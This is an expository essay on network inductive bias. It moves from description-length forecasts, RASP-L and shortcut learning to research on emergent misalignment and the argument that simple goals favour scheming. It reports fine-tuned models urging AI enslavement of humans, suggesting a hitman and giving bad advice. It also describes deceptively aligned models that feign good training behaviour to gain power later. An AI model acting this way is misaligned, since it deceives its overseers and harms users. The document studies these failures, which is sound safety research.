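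To estimate the code length needed to describe a network that uses a given feature, Marty and colleagues trained networks on images in which they had randomly shuffled all the other features. Retraining after every label would have taken too long, so they retrained from scratch at rapidly increasing dataset sizes. They also included partly trained networks as candidates, such as one that recognizes only rough shapes, because these have shorter descriptions and may predict well enough. They then measured how well each candidate predicted labels in the original, unshuffled data.

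To find which feature a network trained on the original data used, they shuffled one feature at a time in the test images and measured the drop in accuracy. They repeated the comparison with different amounts of noise in the colours and labels, and with 1 to 100 watermarks per colour scheme. Adding watermarks delayed the switch, as predicted. Across all these settings, the predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976 and were also close in absolute terms.

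The evidence comes from one small fully connected network and simple images, because the method requires many training runs. The networks also switched features gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch. Marty and colleagues attribute this to their choice of candidates, which each use a separate set of features. Near the switch, a mixture may have a shorter code than either candidate alone.

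### When both goals fit perfectly

In CoinRun's original levels, "get the coin" and "go right" have the same excess code length per label, so more levels of this kind can't change which goal is favoured, as with Solomonoff's prior. With the shortcut and the robust rule, a different code only changed how much data was needed to switch from one to the other, whereas here no amount of this data causes a switch.

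Data that sometimes contradicts the shortcut does help. Suppose 1% of the labels contradict it. A shortcut-based predictor then does best by giving its answer a probability of 99%, which uses about 0.08 bits per label. A robust rule that takes 300 more bits to describe gives a shorter total code after about 3,700 examples. This is consistent with Langosco and colleagues' finding that randomly placing the coin in 2% of levels made a large difference.

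The theory predicts that in a perfect tie, the network uses whichever rule it can encode in fewer bits. But the high correlation is little evidence either way, because it compares switch points and a perfect tie has none.

### Measuring the cost on the network itself

In a footnote, Marty and colleagues point out that a rule's code length depends on the learner, whose basic operations may contain any amount of prior knowledge about the task. The learner here includes the architecture, the optimizer and the method for choosing starting weights. They suggest that pretraining shortens the code for complex rules, so a pretrained network could adopt a robust rule after fewer examples.

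This largely answers the objection that description length depends on an arbitrary language, because the network being forecast now determines the language, rather than the forecaster. We can check this with the two-goal learner, where the coin has scale 3 and the edge has scale 1. Suppose gradient descent always starts from zero and runs until the learner fits its training data, and we encode each target using a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on the learner's output.

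To measure the code length of the coin goal, we use levels where the target follows the coin and the edge is on a random side. The first label takes 0.72 bits. The coin then has an effective weight of 0.9, and the edge has a weight of 0.1 in whichever direction happened to fit. The first level that contradicts the edge's weight gives an output of 0.8 instead of 1, which adds 0.03 bits, and after that the learner makes no errors. For the edge goal, the first label again takes 0.72 bits, but most of the weight goes to the irrelevant coin. The first level that contradicts the coin's weight gives −0.8 instead of 1, which adds 2.34 bits. The totals are 0.75 bits for the coin and 3.06 for the edge.

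Swapping the scales of the two features also swaps their code lengths, so the measured code length depends on the units of the inputs, just as the learned goal does. Code length predicts which feature the classifier will mainly use, but not how much weight it will give each one, since the trained classifier still gives the edge a tenth of the weight.

The prediction is partly circular, though. If a feature's complexity is defined by how many examples the network needs to learn it, we should expect a network with few examples to use a simple feature. The timing of the switch between features is more informative. The theory counts a bit used to learn a rule as equal to a bit saved in encoding the labels, with no adjustable weight between them, and it uses runs in which features did not compete to predict what happens when they do.

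Measuring the code length of "get the coin" requires levels in which the coin and the end of the level vary independently, with a reward that follows the coin. Anyone with enough of these levels could train the agent on them instead. The method also covers only the features that someone has thought to shuffle. Few people would have listed "the green channel" as a possible goal before seeing Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents.

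### A programming language for transformers

A language fixed before training would avoid the circularity. RASP (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) is a programming language for computations that transformers can perform. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) restricted it to operations they expected transformers to learn easily, and called the result RASP-L. RASP-L has no loops, its numbers are small integers, and it allows very little arithmetic on positions. Each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. The paper proposes that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data.

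They tested this on inputs longer than any in training. Transformers did well on the four tasks with short programs, which were counting, sorting, finding the most common symbol, and copying a sequence without repeats. They did badly on the three tasks for which the researchers had no simple program, which were addition, copying with repeats, and parity (deciding whether the number of 1s is even). On addition and parity, they did no better than chance on inputs at least five symbols longer than in training. Changing a task's format could change the result. When transformers wrote out a running tally for parity, with markers for the positions of the digits, all those trained on lengths up to 40 solved length 50 perfectly.

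In one of their experiments, two rules fitted the training data equally well. The input was 20 bits, and the correct answer was 1 only if every bit was 1. The last five bits were always 1 in training, so the data fitted both "all 20 bits are 1" and "the first 15 bits are 1". A rival measure of simplicity is the degree of the polynomial needed to express a rule, and it favours the 15-bit rule, which has degree 15 instead of 20. RASP-L favours the 20-bit rule because one line can search for a 0 anywhere, and ignoring the last five positions would make the program longer. When the only 0 was among the last five bits, the trained transformer was right 100% of the time, as the 20-bit rule predicts. Zhou and colleagues note that this does not hold for ordinary fully connected networks, so RASP-L's success here depends on its resemblance to the transformer.

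This is better evidence about ties than the switch points provide, but it is only one case. Zhou and colleagues admit that some of RASP-L's restrictions may seem contrived, and that finding the shortest program for a task is probably intractable. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that a short program makes a task easy to learn. A large transformer with random weights would tend to mix many computations together before finding a useful one.

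### From short programs to theorems

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces RASP-L with C-RASP, a precisely defined language whose programs count earlier symbols and compare the counts. It proves that if a task has a C-RASP program, an idealized learner trained on long enough inputs will be right on inputs twice as long. This learner fits its training data exactly while keeping the number of layers, the weight norms and several other quantities small. Ordinary training doesn't enforce these constraints, so the theorem doesn't directly cover it.

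The predictions still held up well in experiments. Of 17 sets of strings from an earlier benchmark, Huang and colleagues found programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generalized to lengths of 101 to 150 on the 13 and failed on the other four. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) have since found an algorithm that decides, for any set of strings a finite-state machine can recognize, whether a program exists. Transformers can generalize very differently on sets that look similar to a person, such as strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa and strings built from ab and aabb.

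The right language depends on details of the network. C-RASP can express "an even number of a's and nothing else" only if the transformer receives information about each symbol's position. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) changed the architecture to repeat a step as often as the problem required, and extended RASP-L to match. The extended language has programs for parity, addition and copying with repeats, and the looped networks generalized better than the baselines.

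Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* that the existence of a program is also not enough to predict that a transformer will generalize. One task is to check that a string has more than 64 a's, and another is to check that it has an even number of a's, up to 128. Both have C-RASP programs, but the first needs only the number 64, which takes seven binary digits, while their program for the second lists 65 separate cases. They proved that the number of training examples needed grows at most exponentially with program length. For a threshold of k, this upper bound is polynomial in k for the first task and exponential in k for the second. In their experiments, transformers generalized almost perfectly on the first task and failed on the second at moderate values of k. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that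 the second task needs that many examples.

Zetzsche and colleagues also compare two languages that can express the same sets of strings. One can only express that something happened earlier, so it needs 1,000 nested statements to describe a string of 1,000 a's. The other can count, so it needs only one short formula. Neither language is universal, so the invariance theorem doesn't limit the difference between their description lengths. They prefer the language that counts because a one-layer transformer can learn this task. So even when a language is written down in advance, the reason for choosing it comes from experiments on the networks it describes. The language also has to be able to express the candidate goals, and nobody has written a comparable one for coins and walls in images.

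### How easily a network can extract a feature

One can sometimes estimate a feature's code length from the input alone. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* spread two features across 100 input numbers and varied the scale of each. The core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut less often. When the shortcut's scale was large enough, up to 64 times the core feature's, networks still relied mainly on the shortcut. The paper measured reliance on the shortcut from −1 to 1, where 0 means the same reliance as the statistically best classifier, and one example network scored 0.53.

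Linear models were nearly unbiased because the two features sometimes disagreed in training. The data therefore favoured one particular linear boundary, which a linear model could find whatever the features' scales. This explains the apparent contradiction with the two-goal learner, where the signals never disagree, so what it learns depends on their scales.

In an approximate analysis, very wide networks with one layer of ReLU units are more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of scale and separation, where separation measures how far apart the two classes are on that feature. The network therefore favors a feature that is right 85% of the time over one that is right 90% of the time once the first feature's scale is about 1.24 times the second's. Unlike the two-part code, this rule doesn't include the amount of data, and it predicts which feature the network favors but not how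 strongly.

In images, an object's size can have the same effect as a feature's scale. When a ResNet-18 classifier was given images of a circle and a square whose colours both helped predict the label, it relied more on the larger object, even when that object's colour was the less reliable predictor. On photographs of birds, shrinking the background or removing its colour made similar networks rely more on the bird. A forecaster could measure such properties before training, but only after deciding which parts of the image count as features.

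Inspecting a trained network's internal signals can mislead us about which features it uses. In one experiment in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, networks learned to report both the value of a single input and the parity of four others. They did both perfectly on new data, but the single input's value accounted for far more of the variation in their internal signals. The parity was almost invisible in a plot of the two main directions of variation. Measures of a network's overall simplicity can also disagree. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) smoothed the activation functions of an image model in five steps. An older measure, based on how much the output varies between two images, stayed at 0.31 or 0.32, while their own measure, which compares sensitivity to coarse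 and fine detail, rose from 1.59 to 2.42.

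## Fine-tuned language models that become broadly misaligned

RASP-L and C-RASP describe what a transformer can easily learn from scratch. But chatbots get their final training after they have already learned much from text, and engineers often fine-tune them later (train them further on a smaller dataset). What a model learns in these later stages may depend on which changes are easy to express in the concepts it already has. The best-studied example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

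### From insecure code to bad medical advice

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code. For example, it said that AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. The original model never gave such answers to these questions. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have a similar effect, nor did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a security class.

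Both "write insecure code" and "behave badly" fitted the training data, much as two goals fitted the CoinRun levels. Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralization because the harmful behaviour is diffuse and doesn't seem to serve any goal. But the same question about inductive bias arises, since the models learned the broader rule.

Owain Evans, who worked on the experiments, recalls a small survey in which people who didn't know the result did not expect the fine-tuned models to become broadly misaligned (80,000 Hours, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*). In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) also report that experts failed to predict this in a pre-registered survey, and try to explain why models learn the general solution rather than the narrow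 one.

The forum post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* switches from code to medicine. It describes an attempt to use 6,000 examples of bad medical advice to produce a model that gave bad advice only on medical questions, and it gives the approximate rates.

| Training | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | 60% | 40% |
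| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 with good advice in other fields | Under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice, with a penalty on changes in other fields | Up to 65% | 0% |

Mixing good advice into the training data did not limit the bad behavior to medicine. When a sixth of the data was bad, the model still became generally misaligned, and with less bad data it hardly learned to give bad medical advice. The penalty worked by discouraging changes to the model's predictions on non-medical questions, as measured by their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's predictions. With a weak penalty, the model seemed well behaved outside medicine, but general misalignment appeared when the researchers scaled up the change made by fine-tuning.

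### Comparing the two solutions

Soligo and colleagues trained a narrow and a general version of three kinds of change, all at layer 24 of a 48-layer model. The simplest was a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the model's internal signals whatever the question. The other two were low-rank adapters, known as LoRA. An adapter leaves a layer's weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

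new weights = W + BA.

The matrix A maps the layer's input to r numbers, and B maps those numbers to a change in the layer's output. The researchers used adapters with r = 1 and r = 32.

They first compared efficiency, meaning how low the loss on the medical data was for a given size of change. They scaled each trained change up and down and plotted the loss against the change's norm, which measures distance from the pretrained model. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's.

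To compare stability, they replaced each trained vector or matrix x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy,

where y is random noise at right angles to x. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution. They also took the narrow models, removed the penalty and continued training on the bad medical advice. Both the steering vectors and the adapters returned to the general solution.

In slides for a 2025 talk on this work, Soligo and colleagues also report that, for a given norm, the general solution has a greater effect on the model's predictions about pretraining text. They warn that their measures lack a strong theoretical grounding and that they have not tested them as predictions. Comparing the norms of two solutions requires training both, so the comparison is only possible after training has already favored the general solution.

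### Which norm, and in which coordinates?

Like a ReLU unit, an adapter has a rescaling symmetry, since multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 leaves BA unchanged. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) used this kind of symmetry to rescale the attention layers of a text classifier without changing its predictions. Kim then deleted 22 attention heads from both the original and rescaled versions, choosing them by the size of their gradients. All but four of the deleted heads were the same in both versions, yet one version was then right 94.84% of the time and the other 50.92%.

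Soligo and colleagues used the "effective parameter norm". Judging by the name, this is the size of the whole change BA, which rescaling does not affect. Their finding about loss is even more robust, because they compared the lowest point on each curve, which doesn't depend on how one measures the norm.

The noise test is more delicate because its result can depend on how an adapter's components are scaled. The noise is proportional to the size of each matrix, so multiplying all of B by 10 and dividing all of A by 10 makes no difference. But an adapter of higher rank has several components, and we can rescale each by a different factor. Suppose an adapter has two equally strong components, and we multiply the first one's row in A by 10 and divide its column in B by 10. With ε = 0.1, the noise disturbed each row of A by about 10% of its length before the rescaling. Now A is much larger, and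 the extra noise falls on both rows, so the second row is disturbed by about 71% of its length. The adapter does exactly what it did before but looks far less stable. The rank-1 adapter and the steering vector don't have this problem, and they gave the same result as the rank-32 adapter.

Agreement across the three therefore makes it unlikely that an arbitrary division between A and B produced the result. But each of the three allows a different set of changes, so comparing them doesn't test different parametrizations of the same set. All three also act on the same layer of the same pretrained model, whose coordinates affect the norm too. In many transformers, a similar rescaling can make an internal signal ten times larger without changing any output. An adapter that takes this signal as input then needs only a tenth of the change to have the same effect. If the narrow solution relied on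 this signal and the general one relied on others, the rescaling could give the narrow solution the smaller norm.

The published weights are still the right place to measure if fine-tuning starts from them. For adapters, the division between A and B matters to training as well. Kim shows that if B is c times larger and A is c times smaller, a small step of gradient descent changes BA by

−η(c²U + V/c²),

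where η is the step size, U is the part that comes from adjusting A, and V is the part that comes from adjusting B. With c = 10, the first part counts 100 times as much as before and the second a hundredth. *LoRA Done RITE* (2024) finds that most common optimizers for adapters have a similar dependence. So a different starting division could lead to a different function, though the steering vector, which has no such division, also ended at the general solution.

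### The imperfect "if medical" condition

The general solution had a lower loss than the specialized one, which is enough to explain why training returned to it without the penalty. Inductive bias was therefore not the only thing that could favor it, unlike in the two-goal learner, where every perfect fit has the same loss. It is puzzling that a model that gives bad advice about everything fits the medical examples better than one that specializes in them, and a reader of the forum post asked why.

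The researchers answered that a narrow model has to apply a condition, "if the question is medical", and will sometimes misjudge whether it holds. These mistakes greatly increase the training loss. Suppose the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 80%. The narrow model gives it 85% when it recognizes a medical question, but it fails to recognize one in 20 and then gives the bad answer only 0.1%. On average, the narrow model gives the bad answer a slightly higher probability, 80.8%. But its average loss is 0.72 bits per answer, compared with 0.32 for the general model, because its loss is about 10 bits on each medical question it fails to recognize.

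The reader objected that language models are very good at recognizing medical questions and could treat doubtful ones as medical. A reply in the discussion was that even slight uncertainty puts the narrow model at a disadvantage. If it is 95% sure that a question about jaw pain is medical rather than dental, it has to give its bad advice slightly less confidently, which adds about 0.07 bits to its loss. The general model avoids this loss because it gives bad advice in either case. This is still a hypothesis, but it could be tested, since it predicts that a narrow model will be less confident in its bad advice when a question seems less medical.

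Another reader gave a simpler reason for the narrow model's higher loss. It was also trained to reduce the penalty, and adding a second objective usually makes a model do worse on the first. So the comparison doesn't show that every narrow solution fits worse. The return to the general solution is better evidence, because training without the penalty could have improved the narrow solution instead. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for other solutions in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by varying the learning-rate schedule while fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice. No run was much better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. However, they did not vary the coordinates, and they note that all their runs may have reached the same minimum.

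Soligo and colleagues found one way to get a narrow model without the penalty, by training for many passes on very few examples. They used about four examples for the rank-1 adapter and 15 to 25 for the rank-32 one. These models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin. Training on so few examples may produce a narrow model because, in the two-part code, memorizing four answers takes fewer bits than changing the model's general conduct, while memorizing 6,000 does not.

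### What pretraining supplies

If the condition is what makes the narrow solution hard to learn, "behave badly" must be easy to learn. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Evans suggests that fine-tuning changes the personality of the assistant the model is simulating. Pretraining text contains many characters who are bad in many ways, and hardly any who behave well except when writing Python code. On this view, the model already has the concept of a bad character, and fine-tuning only has to strengthen it. Ebtekar and colleagues would call this an accessible change.

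Several experiments support the idea that fine-tuning uses something already in the model. Soligo and colleagues subtracted a model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting vector to the original model made it misaligned, and removing the vector from misaligned models, including ones fine-tuned on other datasets, made them behave well again.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for such directions before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave a chat model the same answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in the model's internal signals lay in much the same few directions for four unrelated fields. Blocking these shared directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking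 random directions had no effect. Adding the shared directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would learn a narrow rule if the general one were unavailable.

Nadaf also measured curvature along weight directions taken from models that were already misaligned, and found it was about seven times the curvature along random directions. A forecaster who expected training to follow the flattest directions would therefore have been wrong, as with the squared-weight learner. Soligo and colleagues' noise test seems to support the flatness forecast, since the general solution was the more stable one. But they measured the loss on bad medical advice around each finished solution, whereas Nadaf measured curvature around the original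 model. A forecast based on flatness therefore has to specify which loss it uses and where in weight space the flatness is measured.

It is less certain that pretraining is the source. Nadaf's model had already been trained as a chatbot, but Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a model without that training, so chatbot training isn't necessary. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million pretraining documents for text related to the internal features that drive misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested the role of pretraining more directly, using small artificial tasks and raising the share of one kind of behaviour in the pretraining data from 32.5% to 100%. This had little effect on how broadly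 the behaviour spread when the fine-tuning task was easy, but when it was hard, the ratio of the spread to the effect on the trained task rose from about 0.20 to 0.37.

The format of the data also matters, so a single concept of badness can't be the whole explanation. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the content, and the rate of misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. In one model, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice were very similar (a cosine of 0.77, where 1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. In Nadaf's experiment, code did share its directions with the other fields, so the result may depend on how researchers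 extract the directions.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found another effect of surface features, in this case answer length. Training on about 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to cure a misaligned model, and further training on bad advice did not make it misaligned again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the answers were of similar length, the rapid cure largely disappeared, and the researchers could make the model misaligned again.

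Li and colleagues also made a prediction that doesn't require training a narrow solution for comparison. They used the original model's internal signals to measure how far each of 822 prompts was from the average fine-tuning prompt. Prompts closer to the fine-tuning data tended to get worse answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with only −0.07 before fine-tuning. The −0.73 figure is somewhat inflated because they averaged prompts in groups and reported the best layer, but the pattern held across many layers. The original model therefore provides a metric for how far the effects of fine-tuning will spread, much as Brown and Young's matrix did for maze agents. This metric predicts which prompts will be affected most if misalignment spreads, but not whether it will spread, which the experts had also failed to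 predict.

### Do networks converge on the same concepts?

A metric from one model would be more useful if other models had similar metrics. According to John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, many kinds of learner will arrive at the same high-level concepts, because the structure of the world makes certain summaries useful to all of them. If so, the language in which a fine-tuned change has a short description would be less arbitrary, and concepts like "grue" would have long descriptions for nearly every learner.

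The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is easier to test. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as models become more capable, they represent things in increasingly similar ways, even if some are trained on text and others on images. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes no consensus on what the models are converging to.

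Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, challenged part of that evidence. Larger models, and models with more layers to compare, can get higher similarity scores by chance. The researchers estimated the chance level by shuffling which items corresponded to which. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend towards similar overall geometry largely disappeared after this correction, but larger models still agreed more about which items are close neighbours, though not in the same way about the distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, later showed that the correction can remove the overall trend when applied to the best-matching layers, so convergence in overall geometry remains an open question.

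Knowing that two networks agree on each prompt's nearest neighbour isn't enough to predict how fine-tuning will affect them. Suppose one network places three prompts at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and another at 0, 1 and 10. Each prompt has the same nearest neighbour in both networks. But if fine-tuning on the first prompt affects everything within a distance of 5, it changes all three answers in the first network and only two in the second. Tests of whether networks share neighbours also depend on a metric, because they compare internal signals by ordinary distances or angles. Rotating a network's internal coordinates doesn't affect the results, but stretching some of them can, even if the next layer undoes the stretch and the outputs stay the same.

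Even complete agreement on concepts would not determine which of the two solutions the model learns. The narrow solutions show that a model can combine the ordinary concepts "medical" and "harmful". The experts in the survey had both concepts too, but to predict the result they would also have needed to know that adding the condition would be harder for the model than applying the broader concept everywhere.

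## The argument that simple goals favour scheming

Scheming would be much harder to notice than emergent misalignment, where the fine-tuned models give bad answers to ordinary questions. A schemer behaves well in training in order to gain power later, so its training behaviour looks the same as that of a model with the intended goal. Forecasting scheming therefore requires a claim about inductive bias, and a common one is that schemers can have simpler goals.

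### Why a schemer's goal could be short

Evan Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) starts by assuming training so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. Moving the coin in some CoinRun levels exposes an agent that always moves right. It wouldn't expose a schemer that understood the training, because the schemer would fetch the coin wherever it was, regardless of its long-term goal.

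Hubinger compares three kinds of model that would all get perfect scores in training. An internally aligned model has the developers' goal written into it. A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what the developers want and doing it. A deceptively aligned model, or schemer, has a different long-term goal, such as getting gold coins, and performs well in training so that training won't change that goal. All three need a good world model and a good planning procedure, so Hubinger assumes that these parts are equally complex in all three and that only the goals differ.

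An internally aligned model has to contain a full specification of the developers' goal, however complicated that is. A corrigibly aligned model needs a rule for finding out what the developers want, and a slightly wrong rule will sometimes fail. But a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, so training can give it a very simple one. It can then work out how to behave in training by reasoning that misbehaving now would make its goal harder to achieve later. As the developers' goal gets more complicated, the aligned models' algorithms get longer, but the schemer's does not. If training favours short algorithms, it should therefore eventually favour schemers.

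This version of the argument assumes that training converges on much the same simple solution whatever happens along the way, and Hubinger leaned slightly towards that view. Part of the evidence was Mingard and colleagues' comparison of SGD with random weights, but that covered only inputs like the training data. Hubinger also said that networks always choose colour over shape when both cues fit, but the maze agents and image classifiers described earlier show no such fixed preference. Hubinger noted that schemers have to do extra computation to work out how to behave, so a bias towards fast algorithms would count against them.

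Hubinger gave a separate argument for when the path of training matters. Early in training, a model's goal may be to get gold coins in the current level. Gradient descent could correct that goal bit by bit, or it could extend it to cover the whole future. In the second case, a model that understood its training would immediately start doing what the developers wanted. This argument depends on which changes to the weights are easy, and therefore on the parametrization, but not on the length of any program.

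### Three meanings of "simple"

In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity often leave the word vague, and he distinguishes three meanings.

Hubinger mostly relies on what Carlsmith calls re-writing simplicity, which measures the complexity of a network's algorithm by the length of the program when it is rewritten in a language such as Python. That length depends on the language, and Carlsmith is unsure when the dependence matters.

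Parameter simplicity measures an algorithm by how many parameters the network uses to encode it. Carlsmith often prefers this measure because it needs no outside language and because parameters are a resource that training has to allocate. An algorithm that uses fewer of them leaves more for other tasks, which should raise the reward. But training doesn't always use as few parameters as it could. In the two-goal learner with a coin of nine pixels and an edge of one, gradient descent set all ten weights to 0.1, although a single weight of 1 would have fitted the data.

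In the trivial sense of simplicity, "simple" means "probable". "The murderer is a man" is simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" because it takes less evidence to establish. Calling schemers simple in this sense only repeats the claim that they are likely. Carlsmith warns against slipping into this sense because so many goals lead to scheming. Training may be more likely to produce a model from a large class, but that doesn't make any one model's algorithm short.

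Carlsmith also questions whether a simplicity bias would extend to goals. Training may favour simple patterns because patterns in the real world tend to be simple, but there is no true goal for a model to discover. This removes one reason to expect simple goals, though a bias built into the architecture could still affect goals.

### How much a simple goal could save

For the sake of argument, Carlsmith accepts Hubinger's division of a model into world model, planner and goal, and estimates how many parameters a schemer would save by having a simpler goal. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters. A schemer whose goal took a single parameter would therefore save at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of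 the model.

Even this is too generous, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty, if only to appear honest. The comparison should therefore count only the extra complexity of turning a concept the model already has into a goal. Hubinger describes this as adding a pointer, an instruction like "go for that" aimed at part of the world model. The Japanese aesthetic ideal of wabi-sabi may take more parameters to represent than pleasure does, but it isn't obvious why it should take more to point at. Carlsmith imagines a database in which pleasure is the 15th entry and wabi-sabi the 125,355th. In binary, these addresses take 4 and 17 bits. Pleasure has the shorter pointer only because the database happens to list simpler concepts first.

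Carlsmith thinks the argument works better without assuming any link between a concept's complexity and the length of its pointer. Some concepts may be easier to turn into goals, and a schemer can use whichever is easiest. Suppose the world model contains 2^50 concepts, about 10^15. Strings of 50 bits are enough to label them all, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits on average. If the simplest suitable goal for a non-schemer has a pointer of average length, and each bit takes one parameter, a schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

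Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on how training converts bits into probability. If short goals help only by freeing parameters, saving 50 out of a trillion can hardly matter. But if an algorithm of K bits has probability 2^−K, as in Solomonoff's prior, 50 bits favour the schemer by about 10^15 to one. Hubinger's method of comparing the simplest model of each kind makes most sense under a rule like this, which Carlsmith declines to assume. In Mingard and colleagues' small networks, the probability of a function fell roughly as 2^−K, but K measured how well the function's list of 128 outputs compressed, so this result is little evidence about pointers to goals.

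A schemer also has to identify what training rewards before it can play along. An aligned model could presumably use the same mechanism to point to its goal, which would shrink the schemer's advantage in simplicity. Hubinger answers that a schemer works out what training rewards each time it runs, so its weights don't have to store it. That is plausible for a model that derives nearly everything from a compact description of the world. But a language model already has concepts such as "what the user wants" when reinforcement learning begins, so working this out at run time would probably save little space in its weights. Carlsmith adds that the reasoning specific to scheming, such as deciding when to stop playing along, may need parameters of its own.

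Suppose "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal. The argument also implies that if training selected hard for simplicity, whatever its path, a model trained to collect gold coins should end up with that goal. Carlsmith doubts this. One could reply that concepts prominent in training are easier to turn into goals, but this would also make the intended goal and reward itself easier to turn into goals. Strong selection for simplicity would also weaken the motive for scheming, because a model can't protect its goal by playing along if training keeps replacing that goal with simpler ones. Carlsmith concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals, other things being equal, but that the difference may be quite small.

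### The same goals in two codes

The choice of code can decide which goal has the shorter pointer. Suppose a model could adopt one of three concepts as its goal. Its developers intend helpfulness, while hydrogen or money would motivate scheming if the model wanted as much of it as possible over the long run. One code lists the model's concepts from smallest to largest and points to a concept by its place in the list. The other code gives a concept log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the share of training episodes in which the model used that concept most. (The bit counts for the list ignore the cost of marking where a number ends.)

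| Concept | Place in the list | Bits | Share of episodes | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 12,634 | 14 | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| Hydrogen | 1 | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 |
| Money | 100 | 7 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |

In the list, the shortest pointer to a scheming goal is 13 bits shorter than the pointer to helpfulness. In the code based on use, it is 9 bits longer. If a goal with a K-bit pointer has probability 2^−K, the odds are 8,192 to one in favour of scheming under the list and 512 to one against it under the code based on use, even though the network and its concepts are the same.

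Part of Hubinger's argument holds however the list is ordered. If nearly every concept could motivate scheming, a scheming goal will be at or near the top. Even if helpfulness comes first, a scheming goal probably comes second, so helpfulness has very little advantage. But this assumes that pointers work like places in a list. The code based on use can leave a wide gap between the first concept and the next, and training may do the same if only some concepts already guide the model's behaviour.

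To find out which code is closer to the truth, researchers would have to measure how much a model's weights must change before a given concept guides its actions. Soligo and colleagues made a similar comparison by measuring the norms of narrow and general solutions for giving bad medical advice. The answer would depend on the pretrained model and its coordinates, as it did in their experiments.

### Counting schemers

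Hubinger also presents the argument in terms of counting, saying that a model that does well in training is probably a schemer because far more goals are compatible with scheming than with being aligned. The forum post *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks will fail on new data. They describe a network trained on 992 sums of numbers with up to four digits. With 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers, almost all the functions that fit the 992 sums get most other sums wrong, yet trained networks generalize. Training can reach bad solutions too. Other researchers deliberately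 trained networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data, and the weights of these networks were usually close to those of networks that generalize well.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every outcome equal probability when there is no known reason to favour one. As with Bertrand's chords, the result depends on how one divides the outcomes. Giving a die's six faces equal probability works well, but giving every orientation in space equal probability implies that dice would routinely come to rest on their edges and corners.

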